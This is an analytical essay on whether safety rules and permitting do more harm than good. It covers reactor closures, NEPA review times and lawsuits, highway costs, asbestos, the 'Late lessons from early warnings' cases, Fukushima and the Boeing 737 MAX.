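A country that stops building reactors may keep its old ones longer. After Chernobyl, the average reactor in a democracy became nearly four years older relative to reactors elsewhere, and more likely to be of an early design. Makarin and colleagues used a database of accidents and smaller incidents to estimate how risk varies with a reactor's age and design. They predict that Chernobyl made reactors in democracies riskier by about a quarter of the average risk.

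If that is right, fear of nuclear accidents made accidents more likely, a risk-risk trade-off within a single industry. But the American incident reports that Benson studied became much rarer even as the fleet aged. Operators evidently learned to run old reactors better, which a prediction based only on age and design would not account for. Those reports cover mostly minor events, however, so a new design could still be much less likely to melt down.

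### From closures to safety rules

The German study is strong evidence for the critics' complaint about bans and closures, but it provides almost no evidence about strict standards or slow procedures. Elected politicians closed the reactors after protests, and no regulator had raised a standard that the reactors then failed to meet. Abolishing ALARA or speeding up licence reviews wouldn't have kept them open.

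Results from closures also don't transfer easily to reactors that were never built. Neidell and colleagues point out that a new plant is expensive to build, while an existing one is cheap to run. Jarvis and colleagues put the running cost of a German reactor at about $10 per megawatt-hour, when electricity sold for more than four times that. Closing one gave up cheap, clean power from a plant that people had already paid for. A country that decides against a new reactor keeps the money and can spend it on wind farms or on filters for its coal plants. At $5 billion each, the 389 reactors missing since Chernobyl would have cost almost $2 trillion. To show that a rule blocking a new reactor killed people, a critic would have to show how the country used that money as well as what fuel it burned instead.

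The Japanese and German closures also strengthen the case for strict rules in one way, because an accident prompted them. If weak regulation helped cause the Fukushima accident, as Japanese investigators concluded, it also contributed to the later deaths in cold homes. Adding the estimated 4,500 deaths from the shutdown to the 1,362 from the accident itself more than quadruples the death toll, and this total excludes Germans who died from coal smoke after their country closed reactors in response. With the higher toll, a rule that prevents such an accident would be justified at less than a quarter of the accident probability otherwise needed.

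Critics can fairly reply that the public and politicians overreacted, and that the better remedy is to keep sound reactors open after the next accident. But regulators can't count on that. If they expect a single meltdown to close reactors in several countries, they have reason to demand more safety than the meltdown's death toll alone would justify.

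## What permitting records show about infrastructure

Permitting records for highways, pipelines, power lines and wind farms cover far more projects than those for reactors, but they mostly concern environmental review and the public's right to challenge it, not safety standards. Although they can't show whether a radiation limit or a rule about containment steel is too strict, they can show how long a protective procedure takes, which projects people use it against, and how much delay it actually causes. The same questions apply to reactor licensing, which has included a full environmental review since the Calvert Cliffs ruling.

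### How long reviews take

Most federal decisions under NEPA get very little study. An agency can exempt a routine type of action with a *categorical exclusion*. If it expects no significant effects, or doesn't know how significant they will be, it writes a fairly short *environmental assessment*. Only an action with significant effects needs a full *environmental impact statement*. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) counts over 100,000 federal actions a year subject to the law. About 99 per cent of reviews end without an impact statement, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025).

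The remaining 1 per cent includes many of the largest projects. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, found that impact statements finished in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years, down from 3.6 years in 2019. Its data cover 1,903 statements published since 2010. Agencies finished 28 per cent of them within two years, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

Older figures look worse partly because they count the time until the agency's formal decision, which typically comes about three months after the final statement. By that measure, the council's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020) reports a median of 3.5 years and an average of 4.5 for 2010 to 2018. A few very slow projects pull the average up. For 2021 to 2024, the same measure gives a median of 2.5 years and an average of 3.8.

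Environmental impact statements have also grown longer. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) reports that state highway departments drafted 423 of them in the summer of 1971, most under 15 pages long. Congress had said little about what a statement should contain, so judges decided case by case, and agencies wrote more to satisfy them. Even so, statements cost little compared with large projects. The Energy Department's cost an average of $5.8 million between 2003 and 2012, about 0.6 per cent of the price of a billion-dollar project. If environmental procedure makes infrastructure much more expensive, it must do so mainly through delay or the changes that opponents win.

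### How often opponents sue

Defenders and critics of NEPA cite very different litigation rates. Ruple and Race, whose work Bennon and Wilson review, estimated that opponents challenged only about 1 in 450 NEPA decisions in court. Bennon and Wilson found lawsuits against 28 per cent of the projects they studied. Both figures can be right, because the lower one covers every decision, including exclusions and minor assessments, while the higher one covers only large energy and transport projects that needed a full impact statement. The higher figure is therefore more useful to someone planning a power line.

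Bennon and Wilson studied 355 projects whose final environmental impact statements came out between 2010 and 2018. They searched legal databases for lawsuits against each project and checked in 2022 whether it had been built. Opponents challenged 100 of the projects in court, 89 of them at least partly under NEPA.

| Type of project | Number studied | Average review (years) | Share taken to court |
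|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 22 | 2.4 | 64% |
| Pipelines | 18 | 2.1 | 56% |
| Light rail | 16 | 5.1 | 50% |
| Wind | 13 | 3.6 | 38% |
| Transmission lines | 42 | 3.8 | 31% |
| New highways | 31 | 9.6 | 26% |
| Highway improvements | 71 | 7.1 | 20% |

The solar figure comes from only 22 projects, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. Critics of NEPA like the figure because it suggests that an environmental law mostly obstructs clean energy, but the sample leaves out solar farms on private land that need no federal approval or money. Solar farms that do need a federal review are often on public land in the West, where a fight over habitat is more likely.

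The energy projects had short reviews and many lawsuits, while the highways had long reviews and fewer lawsuits. Bennon and Wilson think money explains much of this. A private developer paying for a project during the wait would rather finish the study quickly and risk a lawsuit. A state highway department is spending public money and can keep revising its study until little remains to sue over, which officials call *litigation-proofing*. If so, counting lawsuits understates the effect of the right to sue, because some of the slowest projects never reach a court. But highways also differ from solar farms in engineering and funding, and Bennon and Wilson can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of fear of litigation.

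Most NEPA lawsuits don't end with a judge stopping the work. Federal agencies reported an average of 115 NEPA suits a year between 2001 and 2013, and 32 injunctions. But a suit can still delay a project while lenders wait for the outcome. The Breakthrough Institute's *NEPA Nightmares* calculates that the most contentious suits filed between 2013 and 2022 delayed clean energy projects by just under four years on average. This average covers only the worst cases, so it shouldn't be multiplied by the total number of lawsuits. The institute's later analysis, *The Procedural Hangover*, finds that most NEPA suits concern forest management rather than infrastructure.

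Projects that faced a lawsuit were more likely to be cancelled, even when Bennon and Wilson compared projects of the same type. The lawsuits may not have caused the cancellations, since a badly sited project attracts opponents and also has trouble finding customers. Projects were actually less likely to be cancelled in states with the strictest environmental laws of their own. Perhaps sponsors in those states only attempt projects with strong political support. If so, the laws may stop some projects before anyone proposes them, and those projects wouldn't appear in any list of impact statements.

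### Why highways became so expensive

The interstate highway system is useful for studying how public challenge affects cost, because the United States built roughly the same kind of road for almost forty years, before and after the environmental laws of the 1970s. Planners had drawn most of the routes by the early 1950s. In *Infrastructure Costs*, Brooks and Liscow (2021) collected each state's spending from 1956 on and matched it to the miles opened. In *Can America Reduce Highway Spending?*, they report that a mile cost, in 2016 dollars, about $8.75 million until 1969 and about $25 million by the 1980s.

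They then tested whether states had left the hardest miles until last, but adjusting for slope, water and population density made almost no difference. Changes in construction pay explained only about 6 per cent of the rise, and materials prices stayed fairly flat after inflation. Land can't explain much either, because land purchases and early engineering together never took more than 28 per cent of spending, and that share was falling. The only large change they found in federal design standards was a requirement to build for more traffic, although many small changes could have added up. On this evidence, safety standards were not the main reason that highways became expensive.

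Wealth did rise along with costs. To measure its importance, Brooks and Liscow estimated how strongly income was associated with spending before 1970, then multiplied that by the later growth in income. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each extra $1,000 of family income was associated with $100,000 more spending per mile, a $10,000 rise in income would account for $1 million of the increase. By this method, income and house prices together account for 53 per cent of the rise in costs.

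Richer people may want quieter, less ugly roads and be willing to pay for them, but Brooks and Liscow suspect that what they call *citizen voice* also grew around 1970. Congress passed at least 11 laws, including NEPA, that made agencies consider citizens' concerns. A 1971 Supreme Court ruling about a highway through a Memphis park made it easier to challenge agencies in court. Environmental groups and homeowners organised to use these powers. Consistent with this, states with higher incomes spent detectably more per mile only after 1970.

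Interstate 696, in the suburbs of Detroit, shows how local opposition could raise construction costs. The state built one part in the 1960s with little resistance. The next part would have split a mostly Jewish neighbourhood, and residents fought it for decades, partly through lawsuits. The state eventually put the road in a trench, covered sections with three 700-foot-long plazas, and added noise walls and footpaths. It also hired a rabbi as a consultant. This part opened in the 1980s and cost three times as much as the first.

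The wider evidence for citizen voice is only suggestive. Growth in litigation accounts for 38 per cent of the cost increase on its own, but adding it to income and house prices raises the combined share only from 53 to 65 per cent. The measure is also crude, because it counts court cases that contain the phrase "land use", whether or not they involve a highway. The two main findings are hard to reconcile, because the 53 per cent figure depends on a link between income and cost before 1970 that the other test couldn't detect. Brooks and Liscow acknowledge that the methods give different results.

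Even if they are right, the extra money may not have been wasted. The people beside Interstate 696 got a road that didn't cut their neighbourhood in two. But the federal government paid 90 per cent of the cost of an interstate, so neighbours could demand a trench without considering whether they would have paid for it themselves. Cost per mile can also make the problem look worse than it is. Mehrotra, Turner and Uribe found in *Does the US have an infrastructure cost problem?* that the price of a new interstate lane more than doubled between 1984 and 2008, but spending per mile driven fell by 10 per cent.

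### Fifteen years before one power line

SunZia is a roughly 550-mile transmission line designed to carry wind power from central New Mexico to Arizona. Its developer needed federal permission because much of the route crosses public land.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| September 2008 | Developer applies to cross federal land |
| May 2009 | Government begins the first impact statement |
| May 2012 | Government publishes the draft |
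| June 2013 | Government publishes the final version |
| January 2015 | Interior Department approves the route |
| September 2018 | New Mexico's utility regulators reject the state application |
| June 2021 | Government begins a second impact statement, for a changed route |
| February 2023 | Government publishes the final version |
| May 2023 | Interior Department approves the changed route |
| September 2023 | Construction begins |

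The two impact statements took 69 of the 180 months, or 38 per cent. Another 22 months passed between the final statements and the federal decisions. Most of those months followed the first statement, when the Defense Department objected that the line would interfere with weapons testing near White Sands Missile Range. Almost all of the remaining seven and a half years fell between the first federal approval and the start of the second review, while the developer sought state approval and a better route.

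NEPA therefore accounts for only part of the 15 years, but 69 months is still a long time to study one line. The developer changed the route partly to satisfy the military, and NEPA made that change more expensive by requiring a second study. The review also didn't protect the project from lawsuits. Tribes and conservation groups sued in January 2024, after construction had begun, mainly over the protection of historic places.

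A delay like this can also lead to deaths. If a line would deliver 10 terawatt-hours of wind power a year in place of gas, a five-year delay would lead to about 450 deaths at the German death rate for gas. The rate in the American Southwest is probably much lower because fewer people live downwind, but even at a tenth of the German rate, the delay would lead to 45 deaths.

### Other causes of delay and high costs

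Defenders of environmental review say it is blamed for problems that have other causes. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours strong regulation, concludes that reviews are rarely the main cause of delay over the whole life of a project. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* cites research by Fraas and colleagues, who found that renewable energy projects get through NEPA faster than the average project and that much of their development time falls outside the formal process.

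Developers also need permission from counties, many of which ban or restrict solar or wind projects. Then they need a connection to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical plant completed in 2023 took nearly five years from connection request to operation, compared with less than two years in 2008. NEPA doesn't cause these obstacles, and exempting a wind farm already in the queue from federal review wouldn't connect it any sooner.

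The Council on Environmental Quality notes that its timelines include pauses in the work, which can happen because an applicant changes the plan, money runs out or another agency is late. Agencies must wait 30 days after a final statement before deciding, but the average wait is more than five months. Fewer than half of the projects Bennon and Wilson studied were operating by 2022, at least four years after their statements were finished. Some were under construction, but 16 per cent hadn't started construction and another 14 per cent had been abandoned.

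Agencies often lack the staff to do the reviews. A study of 41,000 Forest Service decisions, which Bennon and Wilson also describe, attributed delays to staff turnover and inadequate budgets. It also found a culture of avoiding lawsuits, which can worsen the shortage because officials who write longer studies for fear of judges need more staff.

Reviews sometimes improve projects. In 1999 the Energy Department finished an environmental impact statement that examined the danger of wildfire at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The laboratory then cleared trees and other fuel from around buildings that held radioactive material. The next spring a huge fire burned across the site without damaging those buildings. Bennon and Wilson, though critical of the process, think NEPA has probably been good for the environment overall, because agencies that must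 study harm sometimes choose to do less of it. They add that analysts should hold NEPA's costs and benefits to the same standard of proof, but often dismiss its indirect costs as unproved while accepting equally unproved benefits.

The best evidence on public transport points to management as the cause of high American construction costs. The Transit Costs Project, based at New York University, compared American rail projects with cheaper ones in Italy, Turkey and Sweden. It estimated that the first phase of New York's Second Avenue Subway cost 8 to 12 times as much as a similar line built using good practice from those countries. It attributed the difference to oversized stations, too many workers on site and heavy use of consultants, among other things. Labour made up 40 to 60 per cent of construction spending in the American Northeast, about twice the share in the cheaper countries. In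 Boston, when the estimate for the Green Line extension reached about $3 billion in 2015, the transit agency simplified the stations and replaced the management, and the estimate fell to $2.3 billion under the same environmental laws.

Management and citizen voice are harder to separate than this suggests. A weak agency gives in when neighbours, other departments and politicians ask for additions, so its stations get bigger. An agency that expects a lawsuit may also hire more consultants. Liscow has come to a similar view since the highway study. He, William Nober and Cailin Slattery surveyed state highway departments and found higher costs where departments had less capacity and fewer companies bid for the work. On permitting, he argues for fewer opportunities to sue, better-staffed agencies and earlier consultation that reaches more than the most vocal residents.

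A broader decline in construction productivity also counts against treating NEPA as the main obstacle to building. Value added per American construction worker was 40 per cent lower in 2020 than in 1970, according to research that Bennon and Wilson cite. Much of the industry builds houses and offices, which seldom need a federal environmental review. Local zoning may have slowed those projects in a similar way, but repealing NEPA would not fix that.

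### Changes to the law

In May 2025, the Supreme Court narrowed environmental review in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court had rejected the government's impact statement, which was more than 3,600 pages long, for including too little analysis of the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed and told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to study and in how much detail. It also held that an agency needn't analyse the effects of separate projects, such as oil wells that others might drill.

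All eight justices who took part agreed on the outcome, but three of them agreed only with the outcome, according to the law firm Milbank (2025). The ruling should reduce the need for litigation-proofing, since judges are now less likely to overturn a study for leaving something out. Agencies may take years to trust this and write shorter statements. They also no longer have to study some harms that could be larger than those along the track.

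President Trump told the Council on Environmental Quality to propose withdrawing its NEPA regulations, which had guided every federal agency since the late 1970s. The council withdrew them in 2025, so agencies now rely on their own procedures and can drop steps they consider pointless. But a pipeline or power line often needs approval from several agencies, and differences between their procedures could make a joint review harder to run.

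In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act, a bill to limit NEPA reviews and lawsuits, by 221 votes to 196 (CSAC, *House Approves Comprehensive NEPA Reform Package*, 2025). In September 2026 two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed it in November by 62 votes to 33 (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026). The House approved it on 1 December by 249 to 176 (EconoTimes, *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote*, 2026), and Trump signed it two days later.

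The act limits the scope and length of reviews under NEPA and the Clean Water Act, with deadlines of one or two years. It also gives opponents only 150 days to sue, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). That limit could end some long periods of uncertainty, but it favours well-funded national groups over residents who need time to find a lawyer.

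Two other provisions address problems that faster reviews would not solve. The act expands federal authority to approve certain interstate transmission lines, which the NRDC's leader had said was missing. It also makes permits harder to revoke. A faster review does little for a wind farm if the next president can cancel its permit, and renewable energy companies wanted this protection because the Trump administration had been obstructing them.

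An unusually wide coalition backed the act, including oil companies, renewable developers and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Many environmental groups opposed it, as did several tribal groups, who feared losing influence over the protection of historic places. Its supporters disagree about what to build. Portuondo (2026) reports in *Trump signs permitting bill into law* that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the act's Democratic sponsors, hopes for more renewable energy, which Trump has not been keen to support. The administration, which backs the law, predicts $1.5 trillion of new energy investment, but the law is only days old and agencies have yet to apply it.

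An earlier reform, the two-year deadline for impact statements that Congress set in June 2023, is the closest thing to a test, although agencies can extend the deadline. The median completion time fell from 2.5 years in 2023 to 2.2 in 2024, and the Council on Environmental Quality expected further reductions. But most of the improvement came before the deadline, when the median fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.5 in 2021. Agencies finished 41 per cent of their statements within two years in 2024, the same share as in 2022.

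The first results of any deadline will also look better than they should. A statement begun after June 2023 could appear in the 2024 figures only if the agency finished it in under 19 months, so the figures left out slower ones. Agencies can also do more of the work before they formally announce a study, when the deadline period begins. The council recommends tracking all statements begun in a given year, including unfinished ones, and says several more years of data are needed to see what the reforms have done.

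## What reviews of past warnings and accidents show

While critics of safety rules cite reactors that never opened and a power line delayed for fifteen years, defenders of precaution point to dangers that governments knew about but did too little to address for decades. The best-known collection of such cases is *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001 by the European Environment Agency, the EU body that supplies policymakers with environmental information. A second volume followed in 2013.

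### How the agency chose its cases

The 2001 volume contains 14 case studies, including asbestos, benzene and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The editors picked well-known hazards that scientists understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. All 14 are false negatives, so the volume can't show how often early warnings turn out to be right.

Many contributors had taken part in the events they described. A scientist who discovered the ozone hole wrote the ozone chapter, and someone who helped set up the first register of an asbestos cancer co-wrote the asbestos chapter. The agency discloses this and says it wanted people who already knew the cases well.

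The editors also asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, precautions that had proved unnecessary. Some suggested a publication listing about 25 supposed scares, but they didn't accept an invitation to submit the strongest half dozen.

The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added case studies on leaded petrol, mercury poisoning and tobacco smoke, among others, and a chapter on false alarms to fill a gap in the first. The editors took advice from the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. Outside experts reviewed the case studies.

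### A century of warnings about asbestos

Asbestos resists heat, and manufacturers put it in insulation, brake linings and many other products. In *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg trace what the British authorities and others knew about the material's dangers.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1898 | Factory inspector Lucy Deane reports that the dust injures workers' lungs |
| 1906 | A French inspector reports about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work |
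| 1918 | North American insurers are refusing to cover asbestos workers |
| 1930 | A British government study finds lung disease in 66% of workers with 20 years' exposure |
| 1931 | Britain requires dust control in parts of manufacturing |
| 1955 | Richard Doll finds ten times the expected lung cancer among long-serving workers |
| 1960 | Researchers in South Africa link asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year |
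| 1998 | Britain decides to ban white asbestos |

The delay in banning asbestos was 100 years if counted from Deane's 1898 report, or 38 if counted from the research on mesothelioma. Deane's evidence would have justified an inexpensive survey of asbestos workers' deaths, though hardly a ban. In 1906 a doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said that all nine people he had started work with had died at around thirty, but the inquiry didn't check the patient's claim.

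Britain had an asbestos rule from 1931, but it didn't cover the workers who installed and removed insulation, even though they were at greater risk than factory workers. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions under it in 37 years.

The long gap between exposure and illness also helped the industry. Factories gradually became less dusty, so at any time a company could say that its sick workers had been harmed by earlier, dustier air and that the current air was safe. Disproving this took another 20 to 40 years, and by then the air had improved again and the company could repeat the argument. Wildavsky's method of learning by trial and error works badly for a hazard like this.

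In 1999 the epidemiologist Julian Peto forecast about 250,000 mesothelioma cases in western Europe over the next 35 years. Gee and Greenberg included other asbestos diseases and estimated 250,000 to 400,000 deaths. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch asbestos ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented 34,000 of the 52,600 cases expected between 1969 and 2030.

Asbestos also saved lives. According to a 1919 estimate, it could have prevented 95 per cent of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires in the 1870s and 1880s, or about 100 a year worldwide. Asbestos brake linings prevented some road deaths. In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* argued, much as critics of regulation do today, that asbestos could save more lives than it could possibly endanger. By the 1990s asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain alone, and substitutes for most uses had been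 available since the 1970s.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In their 2013 chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases where regulators had been too cautious. They collected 88 alleged examples, mostly from four books and reports about mistaken health scares, including one by Wildavsky. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave scientists at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk didn't exist.

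| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The false alarms concerned saccharin, food irradiation, a crop disease and swine flu. American regulators made companies label saccharin as a possible cause of cancer. In 1976 the US government vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people.

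Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced. They found four among 88 cases, but the 88 include 32 they couldn't settle and 11 in which nobody regulated anything. They classed another 32 as either a real risk or a false alarm, and one in eight of those was a false alarm. If half of the unsettled cases also turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on all of them, the share would rise to nearly a third.

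The standard of proof matters because it's very hard to show that something is harmless. In 1959, American officials warned that some cranberries contained a weedkiller that might cause cancer. More than fifty years later, Hansen and Tickner still classed the evidence as unsettled. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of a book by the sociologist Allan Mazur, calls the same scare false. Mazur examined 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, selected by an earlier researcher, and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not valid. That is a false-alarm rate of 42 per cent for warnings, many of which never lead to a rule.

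In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected to an earlier version of the review on similar grounds. He argued that it labelled some risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. Hansen and Tickner accept that the sorting is partly subjective and that other researchers might get different numbers.

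A more serious problem is that the definition doesn't count a rule as a false alarm if it is merely too strict. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive high-altitude forests in the eastern United States, even though a federal assessment found most forests unharmed. That is a fair answer to the claim that acid rain was imaginary, but not to the claim that the controls cost more than the damage they prevented. Similarly, reactors pose some risk, so no rule about reactor safety could be a false alarm under this definition, no matter how many people died from coal smoke as a result.

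Hansen and Tickner dismiss the nuclear example partly because no law had stopped American construction and partly because the critics had ignored radioactive waste and the high cost of nuclear electricity. The objection about waste is fair, but the one about cost is odd, since the critics say that excessive regulation caused much of that cost.

The six cases in which reducing one risk would raise another are also close to what critics complain about. But in one of them, regulators handled the conflict well. Nitrites in cured meat can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism. In 1978 US officials rejected a ban, lowered the permitted amount and required an additive that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no detectable levels of the cancer-causing chemicals.

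The list of cases may also be misleading. It came from critics, who presumably offered their best examples, so the review shows that many well-known stories of needless regulation are weak. But critics could name only scares that people had heard of. If a company abandons a product because approval would cost too much, no regulator acts and no later study clears the product, so the case never reaches a list. Two of the four false alarms also led to no restrictions on a product, since the response to swine flu was a vaccination campaign and the response to the crop disease was to plant more corn.

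Food irradiation is the case that comes closest to fitting the abundance critique. It kills bacteria in food, and US regulators approved it for bacon in 1963. They withdrew the approval in 1968 after animal studies raised doubts, and didn't approve new uses until the 1980s. One estimate found that irradiating a tenth of American poultry could save up to $50 million a year. Hansen and Tickner think the mistake did little harm, because better hygiene can achieve the same result and many shoppers didn't want irradiated food.

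They also suggest that false alarms are rare because courts, cost-benefit tests and industry pressure already make it hard to regulate without strong evidence. If so, the low number comes from a system that isn't very precautionary, and we can't use it to predict how many false alarms a stronger precautionary principle would produce.

### Ignored tsunami warnings at Fukushima

Investigations of major accidents give more direct evidence about weak oversight. In 2012 the Japanese parliament's Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission called the accident "profoundly manmade". It found that by 2006 the regulator and the plant's owner, TEPCO, knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, including the power for cooling the reactors. The regulator didn't require TEPCO to address this risk.

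In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. The main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above the sea, and the company's official estimate was under 6 metres. Managers asked for more research instead of building defences. TEPCO gave the regulator the higher figure on 7 March 2011, four days before a wave of about that size flooded the backup generators.

The commission blamed collusion between the regulators, the government and TEPCO. The main safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Similarly, the AEC had once both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. Japanese regulators had told power companies that they needn't prepare for a long loss of electricity, and then asked the companies to write the justification.

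The commission also identified a rule that might have prevented the disaster. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare to cool their reactors even if an explosion or fire destroyed a large part of the site. Japanese regulators knew about these measures but didn't pass them on to TEPCO. Cost records leave out the accidents that rules like this could prevent.

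But another company did better under the same regulator. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake's epicentre and was hit by a tsunami about 13 metres high. Its builders had put it almost 15 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely. Strict regulation was therefore not the only way to prevent the accident, although regulators exist for companies that wouldn't choose to build on higher ground.

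### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a wrong reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify new airliners, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Congress had encouraged this, partly to speed up approvals. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in 2020 that the FAA's oversight had been "grossly insufficient". Boeing had made MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't know. Some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA learned of safety concerns and didn't report them.

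Boeing also had a financial reason to play down the software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if pilots who already flew the older 737 needed simulator training for the new one.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a solution, and the second crash came about three months after that estimate.

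The case is a warning to reformers who want companies to certify more of their own work. But it doesn't prove that delegation always fails, because the FAA had delegated for decades while American airline travel became very safe. In this case, the FAA failed to properly supervise the people it had delegated to. More specialist staff might have helped, and some abundance advocates want the same for the NRC.

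### Whether safety rules protect a technology

Defenders of precaution also conclude from such accidents that an accident can stop people from using a technology altogether, so a rule that prevents one may lead to more deployment in the long run. For example, Onagawa's owner had taken the precautions that TEPCO hadn't, and the plant survived the tsunami, but none of its reactors restarted until late 2024, more than 13 years later.

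Each company bears only part of the damage that its accident would do to the industry, so it has too little reason to be careful. American utilities recognised this problem after Three Mile Island and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. A regulator can serve the same purpose, and has the power to close a plant.

Gee and Greenberg report a similar argument about asbestos. Johns Manville, once the world's largest asbestos company, was still profitable when it filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of claims from its victims. A former director later wrote that research, warnings and strict dust control would have saved lives, and probably also the industry and "for that matter, the product". That may be too optimistic, because when Canada challenged France's asbestos ban at the World Trade Organization, the judges found no proof that controls alone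 could make asbestos products safe enough to use.

Accidents don't always stop a technology. American regulators let the 737 MAX fly again after a 20-month grounding, with redesigned software and new pilot training, and airlines kept buying it. American utilities were already cutting back on reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, which is often blamed for ending reactor construction in the country. Hansen and Tickner note that by late 1975, more than three years before the accident, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine. It is also hard to separate Chernobyl's effect from the other causes of the slowdown that followed it.

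Even where accidents stop a technology, a rule to prevent them can discourage more building than it protects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has a 2 per cent chance each year of an accident that shuts it down for ten years. On average it runs for 50 years and then stops for ten, so it operates about 83 per cent of the time. A rule that halves the chance of an accident raises that share to about 91 per cent. But if the rule makes plants so expensive that companies build 8 or 9 per cent fewer of them, the gain disappears. The argument is therefore strongest for cheap rules that prevent the worst accidents, such as putting backup generators above the reach of a tsunami.

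### Predicted and actual costs

Defenders of regulation often say that companies and agencies exaggerate what a rule will cost. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the predicted costs of 28 environmental and workplace safety rules with what later studies found. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

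This is weaker support for regulation than it appears. For ordinary rules, predictions of the cost per unit (per tonne of pollution removed, for example) were too low about as often as they were too high. Predicted total costs were wrong mainly because the rules led to less change than expected. Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to install a $1 million filter, but 400 of them ignore the rule or already have one. The total cost is $600 million instead of $1 billion, but the rule also removes less pollution than the agency promised, so the cost per tonne is the same as predicted.

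Rules that used economic incentives, by contrast, did tend to have lower unit costs than predicted. The American programme to reduce acid rain let power plants trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Forecasters had expected permits to cost several hundred dollars a ton, but by the mid-1990s they sold for around $100. Prices were lower partly because railway deregulation had made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, which reduced the cost of complying with the programme.

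Later reviews differ on whether agencies make rules look better or worse than they are. The White House Office of Management and Budget (2005) examined 47 rules and found that agencies had overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs for 22 and underestimated it for 14. Harrington (2006) examined a larger group of rules and found no clear bias.

These studies mostly count what companies spent to comply. They leave out the losses that the abundance critique is about, which come from products that never reached the market and from waiting for permission. They also contain little about reactors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found in 2014 that the NRC's procedures for estimating the cost of its rules didn't produce reliable figures. Predictions of reactor construction costs have usually been too low.

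### How far selected cases can be trusted

A well-documented case can show that a mistake is possible and how it happens. The asbestos case shows that a government can barely enforce a safety rule for decades, and the SunZia power line shows that a change of route can set off a second environmental study. Neither case shows how common these problems are. The agency's 14 hazards might be 14 out of 20 neglected warnings or 14 out of 2,000, and the lawsuits that critics of NEPA collect have the same limitation.

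Investigators who start from a disaster also tend to find a warning that somebody ignored. Judging how much TEPCO's 2008 calculation should have worried its managers would require knowing how many alarming calculations at other plants were not followed by an accident. Critics who start from a cancelled wind farm and find a lawsuit have the same problem, because some projects survive lawsuits and others fail without one.

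Counting cases is also a poor way to compare harm, because a few cases account for most of it. Asbestos alone probably killed far more people than all four of Hansen and Tickner's false alarms. But Jarvis and colleagues estimated that Germany's reactor closures led to about 1,140 deaths a year, and those closures wouldn't be counted as false alarms. If the count leaves out the most harmful cases of overcaution, a small number of false alarms is weak evidence that overcaution does little harm.

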